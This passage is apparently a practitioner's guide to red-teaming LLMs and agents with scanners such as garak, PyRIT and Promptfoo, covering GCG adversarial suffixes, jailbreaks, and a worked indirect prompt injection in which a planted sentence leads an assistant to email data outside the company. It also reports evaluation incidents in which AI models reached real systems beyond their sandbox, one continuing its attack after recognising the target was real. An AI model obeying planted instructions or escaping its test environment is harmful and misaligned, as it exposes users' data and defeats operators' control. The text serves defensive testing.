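A clean scan in English is also limited evidence that the model is safe in another language. *VoxSafeBench* found that the same recording could lead to bias in opposite directions in English and Chinese. This was a test of fairness, not an attack, but it shows that a model's behaviour can depend on the language even when the task stays the same.

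### Scan the version people will use

Companies rarely use a model exactly as its developer released it. They may fine-tune it on their own data, which changes the weights and can accidentally weaken refusals. They may also quantise it, storing the weights less precisely to save memory, and the resulting small changes could affect whether the model refuses a borderline request. They will probably add their own system prompt too.

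Even a harmless-looking system prompt can have a large effect. Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash borderline but harmless requests, each with a blank picture, and it refused 14% of them. When they added a neutral system message telling the model to ignore the picture, refusals rose to 47%. In a separate test without a picture, a system message that only told the model to respond to the text of the request raised refusals by 10 percentage points. The experiment measured unnecessary refusals, not attack success, but it shows that a scan without the real system prompt may test a model that behaves quite differently from the one customers will use.

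Changing where the model runs had a smaller effect. When Zhang and colleagues ran Gemma-3-12b-it through a commercial host and on their own server, the refusal rates differed by at most three percentage points, and one to three of every 100 prompts got a different result.

A company can use the same method to compare its fine-tuned or quantised model with the parent. It sends both models the same prompts and counts how many verdicts change in each direction. Suppose that of 100 prompts, 12 fail against the parent but succeed against the new model, and 2 do the reverse. If changes were equally likely in either direction, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. The company should run both tests in the same session, because hosted models can change between runs.

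If a company only has time for one full scan, it should scan the deployed version. When an attack succeeds, repeating it on the parent model can help locate the cause. If the parent consistently resists the attack, the company should look first at its own fine-tuning, quantisation and system prompt.

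## How do access and the deployment environment limit the choice?

A tester can compare a deployed model with its parent only if they can access both. Someone testing a hosted chatbot may have only the chat window that customers use. Some scanners won't work with so little access, and others will run but skip their strongest tests.

### Four levels of access

Researchers usually divide access into black-box (inputs and outputs only), white-box (weights and internals) and grey-box (somewhere in between). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses this division for tests by outside evaluators. When choosing a scanner, it helps to also separate black-box access through a model's API (the interface through which other programs send it requests) from black-box access through a finished application, because the API gives a tester much more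 control.

| Access | What the tester can see or change | Tests this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every internal calculation | Gradient-based attacks, backdoor scans, searches for glitch tokens |
| Token probabilities | How likely the model was to choose a given token | Measuring rare answers, attacks that need a score for each failed attempt |
| Text-only model API | The answer, and usually the system prompt, settings and earlier messages | Static, adaptive and multi-turn attacks on the model |
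| Finished application | Whatever a user can see and type | The same attacks, with the real system prompt and guardrails in place |

A tester who has the model's weights can run every test in the first three rows, but the weights don't help test the guardrails around someone else's application. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations, so few outside testers could use a scanner that needs weights.

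Token probabilities are most useful for rare events. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting its answer to a harmful request with "Certainly". A tester who sees only text would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing this once, while token probabilities could show that 1 in 1,000 chance in a single request. However, an agreeable first word doesn't guarantee a harmful answer, and some services return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. Providers also have a reason to withhold the probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and architecture.

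The difference between an API and a finished application matters most for multi-turn attacks. Some attacks delete the last message after a refusal, or insert earlier messages that the target never wrote. This works with chat APIs that accept the whole conversation with each request, but many applications store the conversation themselves. According to Microsoft's *pyrit prompt target*, PyRIT stops with an error if an attack needs an editable history and the target doesn't offer one. PyRIT can work around some other missing features, for example by merging a conversation into a single message, though the scan then no longer tests a real conversation.

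Losing these attacks isn't a problem when the test is meant to imitate an ordinary user of the application, because that user can't rewrite the history either.

### Gradient-based attacks and transfer

A gradient-based attack searches for a string of text, often gibberish, that makes a chosen answer more likely. The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds a suffix to the request. For a request x, a suffix s and a chosen opening y, it tries to reduce the loss

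$$L(s) = -\log p(y \mid x, s)$$

The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to start its answer with y. The gradient estimates how replacing each token in the suffix would change the loss. Calculating the gradient requires the model's weights, because the calculation works backwards through every layer. A tester who has only token probabilities may be able to calculate the loss for a suffix they have tried, but has to guess which change to try next. A tester who has only the text output can see that an attack failed, but not how close it came to succeeding.

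A common workaround is to run the search on an open model and send the finished suffixes to the closed one, but suffixes that work on the first often fail on the second. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tuned suffixes on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and reused them against seven others, counting only cases where the attack had worked on Qwen3-4B. The suffixes succeeded 24% to 30% of the time on Qwen3-235B, a much larger model from the same family, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 7.7% for "universal" suffixes and 1.9% for those tuned to a single task.

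Transfer worked better on some older models. In *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025), GCG suffixes succeeded 17% of the time on GPT-4 and 15.5% on GPT-3.5, compared with 9% for the original attack on Llama 2. The paper presents this as evidence of weaknesses that different models share. Another possible explanation is that Llama 2 was harder to attack. A tester who gets a similar result can send the same requests without the suffix to see how many succeed anyway.

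The transfer rate also depends on the suffix. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes were more likely to transfer if they pushed the model's internal state further away from refusal. An attacker could select suffixes with this property, so a test with ordinary suffixes may underestimate what a determined attacker could do.

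It isn't always obvious when a scanner is reusing old attacks. The default configuration in NVIDIA's hosted version of garak includes three probes with "Cached" in their names, for GCG, AutoDAN and TAP, which send stored prompts from earlier searches. TAP, the tree-based attack described earlier, adapts when it runs against the target, but its stored prompts are static. Promptfoo also offers GCG, but its *Data Handling and Privacy* lists GCG among the strategies that run only on the company's servers, so the attack presumably can't use a private target's weights.

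OWASP's *AI security testing* says a tester who has the model's weights may skip full-knowledge attacks if attackers don't have the weights, but should consider attacking a surrogate, a similar model that an attacker could find or train. In OWASP's example, the target estimates a horse's age from a photograph. Attacks that use only the target's output find nothing serious. The tester then trains a surrogate on an available set of horse pictures, and one of the attacks tuned on the surrogate causes unacceptable harm in the target.

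The Qwen results make this advice especially relevant to companies that build on open models. Even if a company keeps its fine-tuned weights secret, an attacker who guesses the model family can download a small model from the same family and tune adversarial suffixes on it. The company should test its own model the same way. For an application built on GPT-5 or Claude, an adaptive attack on the real target is probably a better use of time.

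### Connecting the scanner to the target

Connecting a scanner to a model file or a well-known service is usually easy. According to NVIDIA, garak can load Hugging Face models and ggml files (a format for running models locally), and it has ready-made connectors for Amazon Bedrock and private endpoints on Hugging Face and Replicate. A company's own chatbot usually takes more work to connect, because the chatbot's developers chose the format of its requests and answers.

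garak's REST connector handles many of these applications. The tester writes a template of the request with a placeholder for the prompt, supplies a key if the target needs one, and names the part of the reply that contains the answer. The last step is easy to forget. By default, garak doesn't extract any particular field, and Promptfoo's general web connector also returns the whole response unless told otherwise.

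Some applications repeat the user's message in their replies, which can invalidate a scan. If an attack asks the target to print a certain phrase, the evaluator may find the phrase in the repeated message and record a success even though the target refused. garak removes the prompt if it comes at the start of an answer, but in a structured reply it could appear anywhere.

| Problem | garak (REST connector) | PyRIT | Promptfoo |
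|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual request format | Template | Copy of a raw web request | Template or raw web request |
| Login | Key or client certificate | Details in the copied request, or a prepared web client | Token, client certificate or signed request |
| Sessions | Custom connector | Prepared web client or custom connector | Built-in session settings |
| Streamed answers | Custom connector | Custom code | Custom parser or WebSocket connector |

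PyRIT can control a web browser, which helps when testers can reach the model only through a chat window. It can also load local models, but by default its Hugging Face connector cuts off answers after 20 tokens, which is barely a sentence. Testers should raise that limit before judging the answers.

In a multi-turn attack, the scanner has to send the same session identifier with each message, or the target will treat every message as a new conversation. Promptfoo's *HTTP/HTTPS API* explains how to read the identifier from the target's reply or create one for each test. In a set of single-turn tests, the scanner should start a new session for each test, because a refusal in one could make the target more likely to refuse in the next.

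Many chatbots stream their answers a few words at a time. Promptfoo's *Connecting to Targets* recommends setting up an alternative endpoint that returns the whole answer in one message. Promptfoo's *WebSockets* covers targets that keep a connection open and send partial answers. The alternative endpoint is simpler, but a scan that uses it can miss a weakness in the streaming version. If a guardrail checks only the finished answer, users may read something harmful before the application removes it.

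A scanner can also count error messages as safe answers. Web services attach a number to each reply, such as 200 for success, 401 for a missing login or 429 for too many requests. Promptfoo retries some failures, but by default it accepts replies with any code. If the tester's login expires halfway through a scan, the evaluator may receive hundreds of "please log in" messages and mark them all as safe.

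The tester can set Promptfoo to accept only HTTP status codes from 200 to 299. But some guardrails return an error code when they block an attack, so this setting could leave successful defences out of the total and raise the attack success rate (ASR). garak's list of codes to skip involves the same trade-off. Before the full scan, it is worth sending a harmless question, a follow-up that depends on it, and a request that the guardrail should block, to check that the scanner's log matches what a user would see in each case.

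### Isolated networks and regulated data

On a network without internet access, an adaptive attack may need local copies of the target, attacker and evaluator models. The scanner also needs local copies of any data it normally downloads. garak keeps large files outside its main package, for example on Hugging Face, so the tester should do a trial run on a connected machine and copy everything garak downloads.

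Many models refuse to write attack prompts, so the example in *Proxying PyRIT for fun and profit*, a guide from the security consultancy NCC Group, uses dolphin-llama3:8b, a small open model, as the attacker. Each turn takes three requests, and the first includes the whole conversation with the target so far, so the attacker must handle long inputs. A small local attacker is also likely to be less capable than the best online models, which makes a low ASR weaker evidence that the target is secure.

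Promptfoo runs on the tester's machine, but some tests need the company's servers, including the harmful-content and bias plugins, indirect prompt injection and several jailbreak strategies. One setting turns off remote generation but doesn't stop usage reports, licence checks or sharing. Promptfoo's *Frequently asked questions* lists further settings for offline use but warns that they are "not a network firewall". A tester who needs real isolation has to block outgoing connections separately or buy the on-premises edition, which can run every plugin without outside servers.

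A hospital or bank may have internet access but no permission to send patient or customer records to another company. Tests for data leaks make this harder, because a successful attack makes the model reveal such records, and an outside evaluator would then receive them.

Promptfoo uses its own servers for grading if the tester has no OpenAI key or suitable login. It sends them the prompt, the target's answer and the grading criteria. With an OpenAI key, grading goes through the tester's OpenAI account, which may be no more acceptable to a regulator. Promptfoo treats grading and attack generation separately, so choosing a different grader doesn't necessarily change where the attacks come from. The command that creates poisoned documents for testing always sends the complete documents to Promptfoo's servers.

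The simplest solution is to test a copy of the application that contains only invented records, and to search the answers for those records with a fixed rule on the tester's machine. If the test has to use real data, the evaluator should run locally, and the transcripts need the same protection as the data.

### Production systems and build pipelines

By default, NVIDIA's hosted garak sends about 79,070 requests, which could easily exceed a production system's rate limit. PyRIT lets the tester set a maximum number of requests per minute, and garak retries when it receives HTTP code 429 (too many requests). Promptfoo suggests putting the scanner's name in each request and exempting those requests from the limit.

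A scanner's exemption from the rate limit should not extend to the guardrails. The exemption also removes a defence, because an attacker who can send only a few messages an hour searches for weaknesses more slowly. OWASP advises testers to check whether rate limits or detection can stop such a search, so at least one test should run without the exemption.

By default, garak includes its name in its web requests, which helps the system's owner tell a scan from an attack. But if a firewall blocked every request with that name, the target would look perfectly safe.

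A scan of a live system can also send real emails, fill a database with junk or alarm the staff who watch for attacks. Scanning a separate test copy avoids most of these problems. OWASP recommends giving the copy the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the production system.

In a build pipeline, the scanner has to start, log in and return a result without anyone's help. Promptfoo has a ready-made GitHub Action for this. garak runs from the command line, and PyRIT needs a script. The machine that runs the pipeline must also be able to reach the target, which may not be possible from the cloud if the target is on an internal network. The pipeline should report a failed connection separately from a failed security test, or developers will soon ignore both.

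### Permission to test

Even with a password or an API key, a tester needs written permission from the system's owner to attack the system, and a scan without it may be illegal. The agreement should state which systems and accounts the test covers, when it will run, how many requests it may send, who will see the transcripts, and whom to call if something breaks.

A chatbot's owner may not be able to authorize every test, because the chatbot often runs on another company's model and sends data to other services, each with its own terms. Some providers restrict attempts to get around their safeguards, even when the customer is testing its own application. The tester should check the current terms and ask the provider if they are unclear.

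Testers should also run the scan from a separate account from the one the company's real application uses. If the two share an account and the provider's automatic abuse checks suspend it because of the attacks, the application could go offline.

### Scans with and without guardrails

OWASP advises testers to send attacks through the system's own interface, so that the test includes the production filters. This shows what an attacker could achieve today. A second scan of the model without those filters shows what would happen if they failed or an attacker bypassed them. Both scans should use the same prompts, system prompt, settings and evaluator.

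PyRIT can also test Prompt Shield, a Microsoft guardrail, without connecting it to a model. Prompt Shield looks for jailbreak attempts, not harmful subjects, so the tester shouldn't count it as a fault if a plainly worded harmful request passes, as it may.

Suppose a tester makes 200 attempts against the bare model and 80 succeed, for an attack success rate (ASR) of 40%. With the guardrail on, 16 of the same attempts succeed, which lowers the ASR to 8%, an 80% reduction. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the guarded rate runs from about 5% to 13%.

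The filter may not have caused the whole drop, since the model's answers vary between runs. Suppose 66 of the 80 attempts that succeeded in the first scan fail in the second, and 2 that had failed now succeed. If the filter's log shows that it blocked only 58 of the 66, the other 8 probably failed because the model answered differently. Promptfoo can record whether a guardrail flagged each answer if the application reports it.

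The 8% attack success rate also applies only to the attacks tested, which the filter's developer may already have seen. If the tester studies what gets blocked and writes 50 new attacks, and 15 succeed, the rate for those is 30%, though the filter hasn't changed. Retries also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt has an independent 8% chance, an attacker with ten tries would succeed at least once 57% of the time.

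Other combinations need different responses:

| Bare model | With guardrail | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High ASR | Low ASR | The filter stops these attacks, but anyone who gets past it faces a weak model |
| High ASR | High ASR | The filter doesn't recognise these attacks, or isn't switched on |
| Low ASR | Low ASR | The test gave the filter little to do, so the result says little about it |
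| Low ASR | High ASR | The evaluator may be misreading the filter's messages, or the settings differ |

An evaluator that looks for typical refusal phrases may count a blocked attack as a success. For example, the guardrail might replace a harmful answer with "Let's get back to your order", which contains no such phrase. Reading ten of the blocked answers is usually enough to find this mistake.

When a company scans a hosted model without its own guardrail, the provider's filters may still be active, because the company can't always turn them off. Comparing that scan with one that includes the guardrail then measures what the guardrail adds to the provider's protection.

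OWASP also recommends testing the guardrail with harmless requests. If the filter in the example blocked 10 of 200 ordinary customer questions, the company would have to decide whether the lower ASR justified a 5% false-positive rate.

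## What changes when the target is an agent or reads outside documents?

The guardrail tests above send every attack through the chat window, as a hostile user would. But many applications also read emails, web pages and shared documents, and anyone who can write to one of these sources can attempt an indirect prompt injection. The attacker never talks to the application, and the user may be an unsuspecting victim, as Promptfoo's *Indirect Prompt Injection Plugin* notes.

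The attack works because a model receives everything as text. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that LLMs have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data. An application can label a passage as a quotation from a document, but the label is only more text, and the model may still follow instructions in the passage.

A scan of the chat box misses attacks hidden in outside text because it puts hostile text only in the user's messages. It also tends to judge only the model's reply, so it can miss damage an agent does through its tools. For example, a model may refuse when a user asks it to send the customer list to a stranger, but send the list when the same request appears in a supplier's invoice.

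### A harmless test, step by step

Suppose a company's assistant uses documents in a shared folder to answer employees' questions. It can send email, but it must never email anyone outside the company. The tester makes a copy of the assistant and replaces its email tool with a dummy that has the same name and description. The dummy records each request and returns the usual confirmation, but sends nothing.

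1. The tester adds an invented travel policy to the copy's folder. One sentence tells any AI assistant reading the page to email a reference number to an outside address.
2. Once the search index includes the new file, the tester asks an innocent question about the hotel allowance.
3. The retrieval step finds the policy and places the matching passage in the model's context, next to the system prompt and the question.
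4. The model follows the planted sentence and calls the email tool.
5. The dummy records the outside address and the reference number, and confirms that the message has gone.
6. The assistant tells the employee, correctly, that the hotel allowance is £140 a night.

An evaluator that reads only the final answer would record a pass. The evidence of the attack is in the dummy tool's log.

A test can also pass because the attack never reached the model. Suppose the tester asks 40 different questions, retrieval returns the planted passage for 10 of them, and the agent calls the tool in 4 of those 10 cases. The ASR is 10% across all attempts, which describes the whole application under those particular questions, but 40% when the model saw the attack. The 40% figure is the better warning, because an attacker can write a document to match the questions employees ask most often.

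The tester should therefore log which passages retrieval returned. Running the same questions without the planted sentence also helps show whether the assistant sends such emails anyway.

### What the scanner needs

Some tools automate most of these steps. Microsoft's *XPIA* (the company's term for indirect injection) describes how RAMPART, a Python testing library, places hostile content in a file, mailbox or other source, waits for indexing, sends harmless prompts and checks what the agent did. RAMPART then removes the planted content, even if the test ends in an error.

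With Promptfoo's plugin, the tester names a variable in the prompt that will hold untrusted text, and the plugin fills it with attacks and inspects the output. This tests the model quickly, but it skips the search and the conversion of files into text, which could remove a hidden instruction or expose one. A team whose application accepts Word files should test it with Word files, which RAMPART can produce.

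The scanner must also track state, because some attacks take effect later. Debenedetti and colleagues describe an instruction that tells the agent to wait for a user request that needs the right tool. To catch this, the scanner must continue the conversation after the agent has read the document. If the agent has long-term memory, the scanner should also open a new session under the same account. Promptfoo has a ready-made test for poisoned memory. It gives the agent something to remember, sends a message meant to corrupt that memory, and then sends a follow-up question that depends on the original information.

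To judge actions, the scanner needs a record of the agent's tool calls. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* recommends traces, which the application produces as it runs to record its model calls, guardrail decisions, tool calls and searches. With traces, a grader can distinguish an agent that refused from one that said it refused but called the forbidden tool anyway. The developers may first have to add tracing to the application, and a trace filter that is too narrow can hide the calls the grader needs.

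If RAMPART has access only to the agent's text and detects neither a successful attack nor a tool call, it changes its verdict from "safe" to "undetermined". This rule is sensible because missing evidence would otherwise count as a pass.

The name of the tool an agent calls often isn't enough to tell whether an attack succeeded. The assistant in the example may email colleagues routinely, so the evaluator has to check the recipient. It should also record the agent's request separately from the result. If the permission system blocks a forbidden email, the attack has failed but has still taken control of the model, and the next attack might request something the system allows.

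Fixed rules can check most of this. An LLM judge costs more, is less consistent, and, as Debenedetti and colleagues point out, might be hijacked by the same injection that hijacks the agent.

A rule that flags forbidden tool calls won't catch every attack. Kutal (2025) demonstrates one in which a manipulated résumé gets a recruiting application to favour a particular candidate. The attack succeeds if the application makes the wrong recommendation, even if it never calls a forbidden tool. A tester could look for this by comparing the rankings with and without the planted text, over enough runs to allow for random variation.

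### Did the agent still do its job?

An agent that never read outside text would resist every indirect injection but would be useless for most of its work. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore use three measures, shown here with invented results for two agents.

| Measure | Meaning | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign utility | Share of user tasks completed when there is no attack | 90% | 40% |
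| Utility under attack | Share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects | 70% | 35% |
| Targeted ASR | Share of attacked cases in which the agent does what the attacker intended | 10% | 4% |

Agent B has the lower ASR, but it also fails most of its ordinary tasks and may fail the attacker's task for the same reason. Giving both agents the attacker's goals as ordinary user requests would test this. AgentDojo includes this check, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*.

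Suppose A completes 95% of those requests and B completes 40%. Dividing each ASR by these rates gives 10.5% for A and 10% for B, so B is less capable but hardly more resistant. The adjustment is rough because an agent might refuse a malicious goal that a user states openly.

The attacks also reduced the share of work A completed by 20 percentage points, twice its ASR. So in roughly another 10% of cases, the attack disrupted the task without achieving the attacker's goal, which would be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working.

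### AgentDojo and its successors

AgentDojo, the benchmark that uses these measures, simulates four settings: an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has tools that read and change simulated data, and it marks places where the attacker's text can go, such as the body of an email. After each run, a short program checks the simulated data, for example to see whether money has moved.

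Debenedetti and colleagues paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting. The office setting has 40 tasks and 6 goals, which gives 240 cases, and the four settings together have 629. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports that there are now more than 900. These cases are far from independent, because the original 629 use only 27 attacker goals. An agent that carries out an attacker's goal during one of the bank's user tasks may carry out the same goal in all 16.

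The 2024 scores are out of date, but some of the experiments are still useful for designing tests. One attack used the names of the model and the user. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded 45.8% of the time with neutral wording and 47.7% with the correct names. Getting either name wrong cut that to about 23%, so a scanner that fills in a default name could report about half the attack's real success rate. Choosing the best of four phrasings for each task raised the success rate by about another 10%, so a test with a single phrasing probably underestimates the risk.

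The low transfer rates for attack suffixes, described earlier, also come from this kind of test. An attacker who adapts to the target might succeed much more often.

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in all four settings, with two attack surfaces, to see whether security comparisons between models stayed the same. As the title suggests, a model's result on one surface may be a poor guide to its result on the other. A tester should include every source the agent reads, even if the results from the first are reassuring.

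*StepGuard* (2026) presents a guardrail that checks an agent's steps, and uses both AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. AgentDyn has longer tasks, in settings such as shopping and GitHub, that require agents to revise their plans along the way. Some of its third-party instructions are helpful, so an agent can't do well by ignoring every instruction it finds. The paper also uses AgentHarm, which instead tests whether an agent refuses a malicious request from its own user.

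Some recent tests use working agents instead of a benchmark. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *A.I.G Red Team's DeepSeek Harness test* (2026) reports 14,560 runs of Tencent's scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, against an agent called DeepSeek Harness. The "fake_completion" style of attack succeeded 17.0% of the time in plain text. Tencent found that the risk wasn't concentrated in one input, and that file formats, installed skills and tool permissions also exposed the agent to attack. The 17.0% can't be compared with an AgentDojo score because the attacks, tasks and evaluators differ.

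AgentDojo is most useful for choosing a model or a defence. It can't show whether a company's assistant will misuse the company's own tools unless the team adds those tools to the benchmark and writes new tasks.

### How five tools test agents

The tools differ most in where they put the attack and what they look at afterwards.

| Tool | Where the attack arrives | What the verdict is based on |
|---|---|---|
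| garak (agent probe) | Chat | An LLM judge's reading of the reply |
| PyRIT | Any source the tester connects, such as cloud storage | A scorer's reading of the returned text |
| Promptfoo | Chat, a prompt variable or a generated web page | The reply, plus tool calls if the agent produces traces |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Documents, retrieved text and web pages | A judgement of meaning, at least in the DeepSeek test |
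| Scenario | Chat | An LLM judge, plus the tester's own checks on tool calls |

The agent probe in garak reads a list of the agent's tools from a file, or asks the agent what tools it has. A second model then looks for weaknesses in each tool and writes up to five attacks. Supplying the list is safer, because the agent may leave a tool out.

garak calls the probe multi-turn, but each turn starts a new conversation, so it can't show whether an earlier message affects a later action. The judge can also be wrong in both directions. An agent that falsely claims to have run a command may count as broken, and one that runs the command without mentioning it may count as safe. The probe is off by default, so an ordinary garak scan doesn't include it.

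PyRIT separates the place where the attack goes in from the application that reads it. In the *Cross-domain Prompt Injection (XPIA) Workflow*, the tester uploads a file containing the attack to cloud storage and then has an AI system summarise it. If PyRIT can't operate the application, another version of the workflow pauses while a person does so and pastes in the answer. The scorer normally receives only the application's reply, but the tester can write the function that returns it and could have that function return the tool log as well.

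Promptfoo can generate a realistic web page with a hidden attack for a browsing agent to visit. When a tester turns tracing on, Promptfoo by default gives compatible attack strategies a summary of the traces, including which tools the agent called and which guardrails blocked it. This helps find weaknesses, but it can distort the results because most real attackers wouldn't have that information. To measure what an outsider could do, the tester should stop sending traces to the attack strategies and keep them for grading.

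AI-Infra-Guard has a dedicated test for indirect injection. Tencent's *AI-Infra-Guard indirect-injection-detection* recommends it for any agent that accepts documents, files or web pages. A buyer should ask whether the test's findings come with a record of the agent's actions.

Scenario, a testing framework from the company LangWatch, normally has a simulated user talk to the agent. For a security test, an attacking model replaces the simulated user and escalates its attack over 30 turns by default. After every reply, the tester's code can check whether the agent has called a restricted tool, such as one that transfers money. LangWatch's *Red Teaming* recommends 50 turns because agents that resist at first "often break by turn 20", but gives no data for this.

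LangWatch describes no way to plant a document. A tester could still turn one of Scenario's normal tests into a reasonable test for indirect injection by planting a document by hand, keeping the ordinary simulated user and adding a check for the forbidden tool call.

### OWASP's list for agents

In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with input from more than 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). The risk names below come from Promptfoo's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

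| Risk | What a test has to observe | Closest tests in the five tools |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Actions that serve a planted instruction | PyRIT, Promptfoo, AI-Infra-Guard |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Tool calls and their arguments | garak, Promptfoo, Scenario |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Whose account and data the agent used | Promptfoo, Scenario |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Skills, servers and other outside parts | AI-Infra-Guard, Promptfoo (partly) |
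| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Commands the agent runs | Promptfoo |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Behaviour after the poisoned message | Promptfoo |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Messages between agents | Promptfoo (loosely) |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | The effect of one error on later steps | Promptfoo (loosely) |
| ASI09 Human Agent Trust Exploitation | What people do with the agent's advice | Promptfoo (loosely) |
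| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Harmful actions behind normal-looking behaviour | Promptfoo (loosely) |

Promptfoo has tests labelled for all ten risks, but some cover only part of the risk they are labelled for. For cascading failures, it uses tests for invented facts, misinformation and repeated text. These may find an error that could start a cascade, but they don't show whether a second agent would act on it. To check that, the tester would have to put a known error into one agent's output and follow it through the others. Human trust is even harder to test automatically, because the outcome depends on what a person does with the advice.

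Other tools use OWASP labels too. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Why AI Agent’s Memory Becomes Attacker’s Data Goldmine* (2026) describes an AI-Infra-Guard module whose reports cite the agentic list. garak tags its agent probe only from the list for LLM applications, so a search for agentic risks wouldn't find it. LangWatch's *How an attack runs* mentions OWASP packs without specifying the list.

A buyer who wants to learn more about a scanner than its labels could run it on FinBot, an OWASP application built for practising agent security, and check what it finds.

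### Isolating the test

An agent test tries to make software do something harmful, so the tester has to make every tool within its reach safe beforehand.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a July 2026 review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, models that were supposed to attack simulated targets reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompt told the models they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular. One of the invented target companies also shared its name with a real website. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

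Anthropic had asked these models to break into computers, which is more dangerous than testing an office assistant, but the same mistake could happen in any agent test. Telling an agent that it is in a simulation doesn't isolate it, and if the statement is false, the agent may treat real systems as part of the exercise. One of Anthropic's models continued its attack even after recognising that the target was real. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. This is the company's own account, and when it published, it was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent evaluation organisation.

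Anthropic concludes that carefully checking every internet connection before the evaluations and monitoring live during the evaluations would have exposed the problem sooner. It also thinks a prompt clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have helped.

For an ordinary agent test, the network should block all outgoing connections except the few the test needs, such as a hosted model's connection to its provider. The tester can then try to open an outside website from each machine and tool in the setup, and every attempt should fail. If the provider's service includes web search, the tester has to turn it off separately, because the search runs on the provider's computers, where the tester's firewall can't block it. The safest domains for invented companies and email addresses end in .test or .invalid, which internet standards reserve so that they can't belong to anyone.

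Isolation can still fail. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. So it makes sense to give the agent only dummy accounts, with invented data and no permissions on real systems. Someone who can stop the run should also watch the tool log live.

The tools should either do nothing, like the dummy email tool, or change only things the tester can restore. When Promptfoo tested an OpenClaw agent in a lab, it directed the agent's text messages, emails and social media posts to stand-ins on the same machine. A malicious web page got the agent to send unauthorised messages, but they reached only the stand-ins.

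Restoring a saved copy of the whole environment after each run is better than deleting only the planted document, because the agent may have copied the document's instructions into its memory or another file. The next test would then start with an already compromised agent.

A scanner that uses an LLM to read the agent's replies may need the same protection, because it reads hostile text too and may have tools of its own. Tencent hardened AI-Infra-Guard's scanning agents against indirect injection in version 4.1.9, released in May 2026. It is still safer to run any such scanner inside the isolated network, with an account that can't change anything outside the test.

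## How accurate are scanners' results?

A scan can report the wrong success rate even when it sends sensible attacks to the right part of an application, if the evaluator misclassifies the answers. In one test recorded by AVID (2026), garak sent a DAN jailbreak to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and two of garak's detectors scored the same 127 answers. One detector found no successful attacks, while the other found 60, or 47%.

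The detector that found nothing searches for a few fixed markers, including "[DAN]" and "DAN Mode enabled", according to the garak reference manual. The one that found 60 counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. If the model ignored the role play and wrote something harmless, the two would disagree. They would also disagree if it gave forbidden help without printing a marker. Nobody can tell from the two numbers how many of the answers were harmful. (File scanners have the same problem, as the disagreements over ClawHub skills showed.)

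An evaluator can miss an attack that succeeded, which lowers its sensitivity, or count a failed attack as a success, which lowers its specificity. Researchers have measured these errors by having people label some of the model's answers and comparing those labels with the evaluator's verdicts.

### Four scanners in 2024

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman et al., 2024) compares garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval. The Fujitsu researchers sent about 5,000 prompts to four models: Llama 3 8B, Command R, Mistral Small and GPT-4o. They also labelled 1,045 attacks and answers by hand to check the scanners' evaluators.

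| Scanner | Attack type | Prompts | ASR across the four models | Highest error on any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Jailbreak | 802 | 39–73% | 17.2% |
| garak | Gradient-based | 41 | 36–51% | 0.2% (doubtful) |
| garak | Context and continuation | 2,852 | 11–25% | 26.4% |
| garak | Code generation | 252 | 46–82% | 18.3% |
| PyRIT | Jailbreak | 310 | 7–30% | 15.8% |
| PyRIT | Multi-turn | 20 | 9–45% | 22.7% |
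| Giskard | Jailbreak | 90 | 8–57% | 12.6% |
| Giskard | Context and continuation | 100 | 16–40% | 15.6% |
| CyberSecEval | Code generation | 757 | 10–20% | 19.8% |
| CyberSecEval | Jailbreak | 251 | 45–51% | 14.3% |

The largest error, 26.4%, was for garak's context and continuation tests on Command R. Brokman and colleagues say this corresponds to a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. If that means the evaluator missed 37% of successful attacks, its sensitivity was 63%.

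Errors of this size matter most when few attacks succeed. On Command R, CyberSecEval flagged 10% of the code answers and had an error of 19.3%, so it was wrong about more answers than it flagged. Assuming the hand-labelled answers were typical, it missed successful attacks in between 9.3% of the answers (if every flag was false) and 19.3% (if every flag was right), so the true success rate was between 9% and 29%.

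Some of the mistakes had simple causes. One of Giskard's rules treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the model had just offered to write unethical content. One of garak's rules looked for "ANTI-DAN:" and missed an answer that began "ANTI-DAN here!" because there was no colon after "ANTI-DAN". The garak manual still lists the string with the colon.

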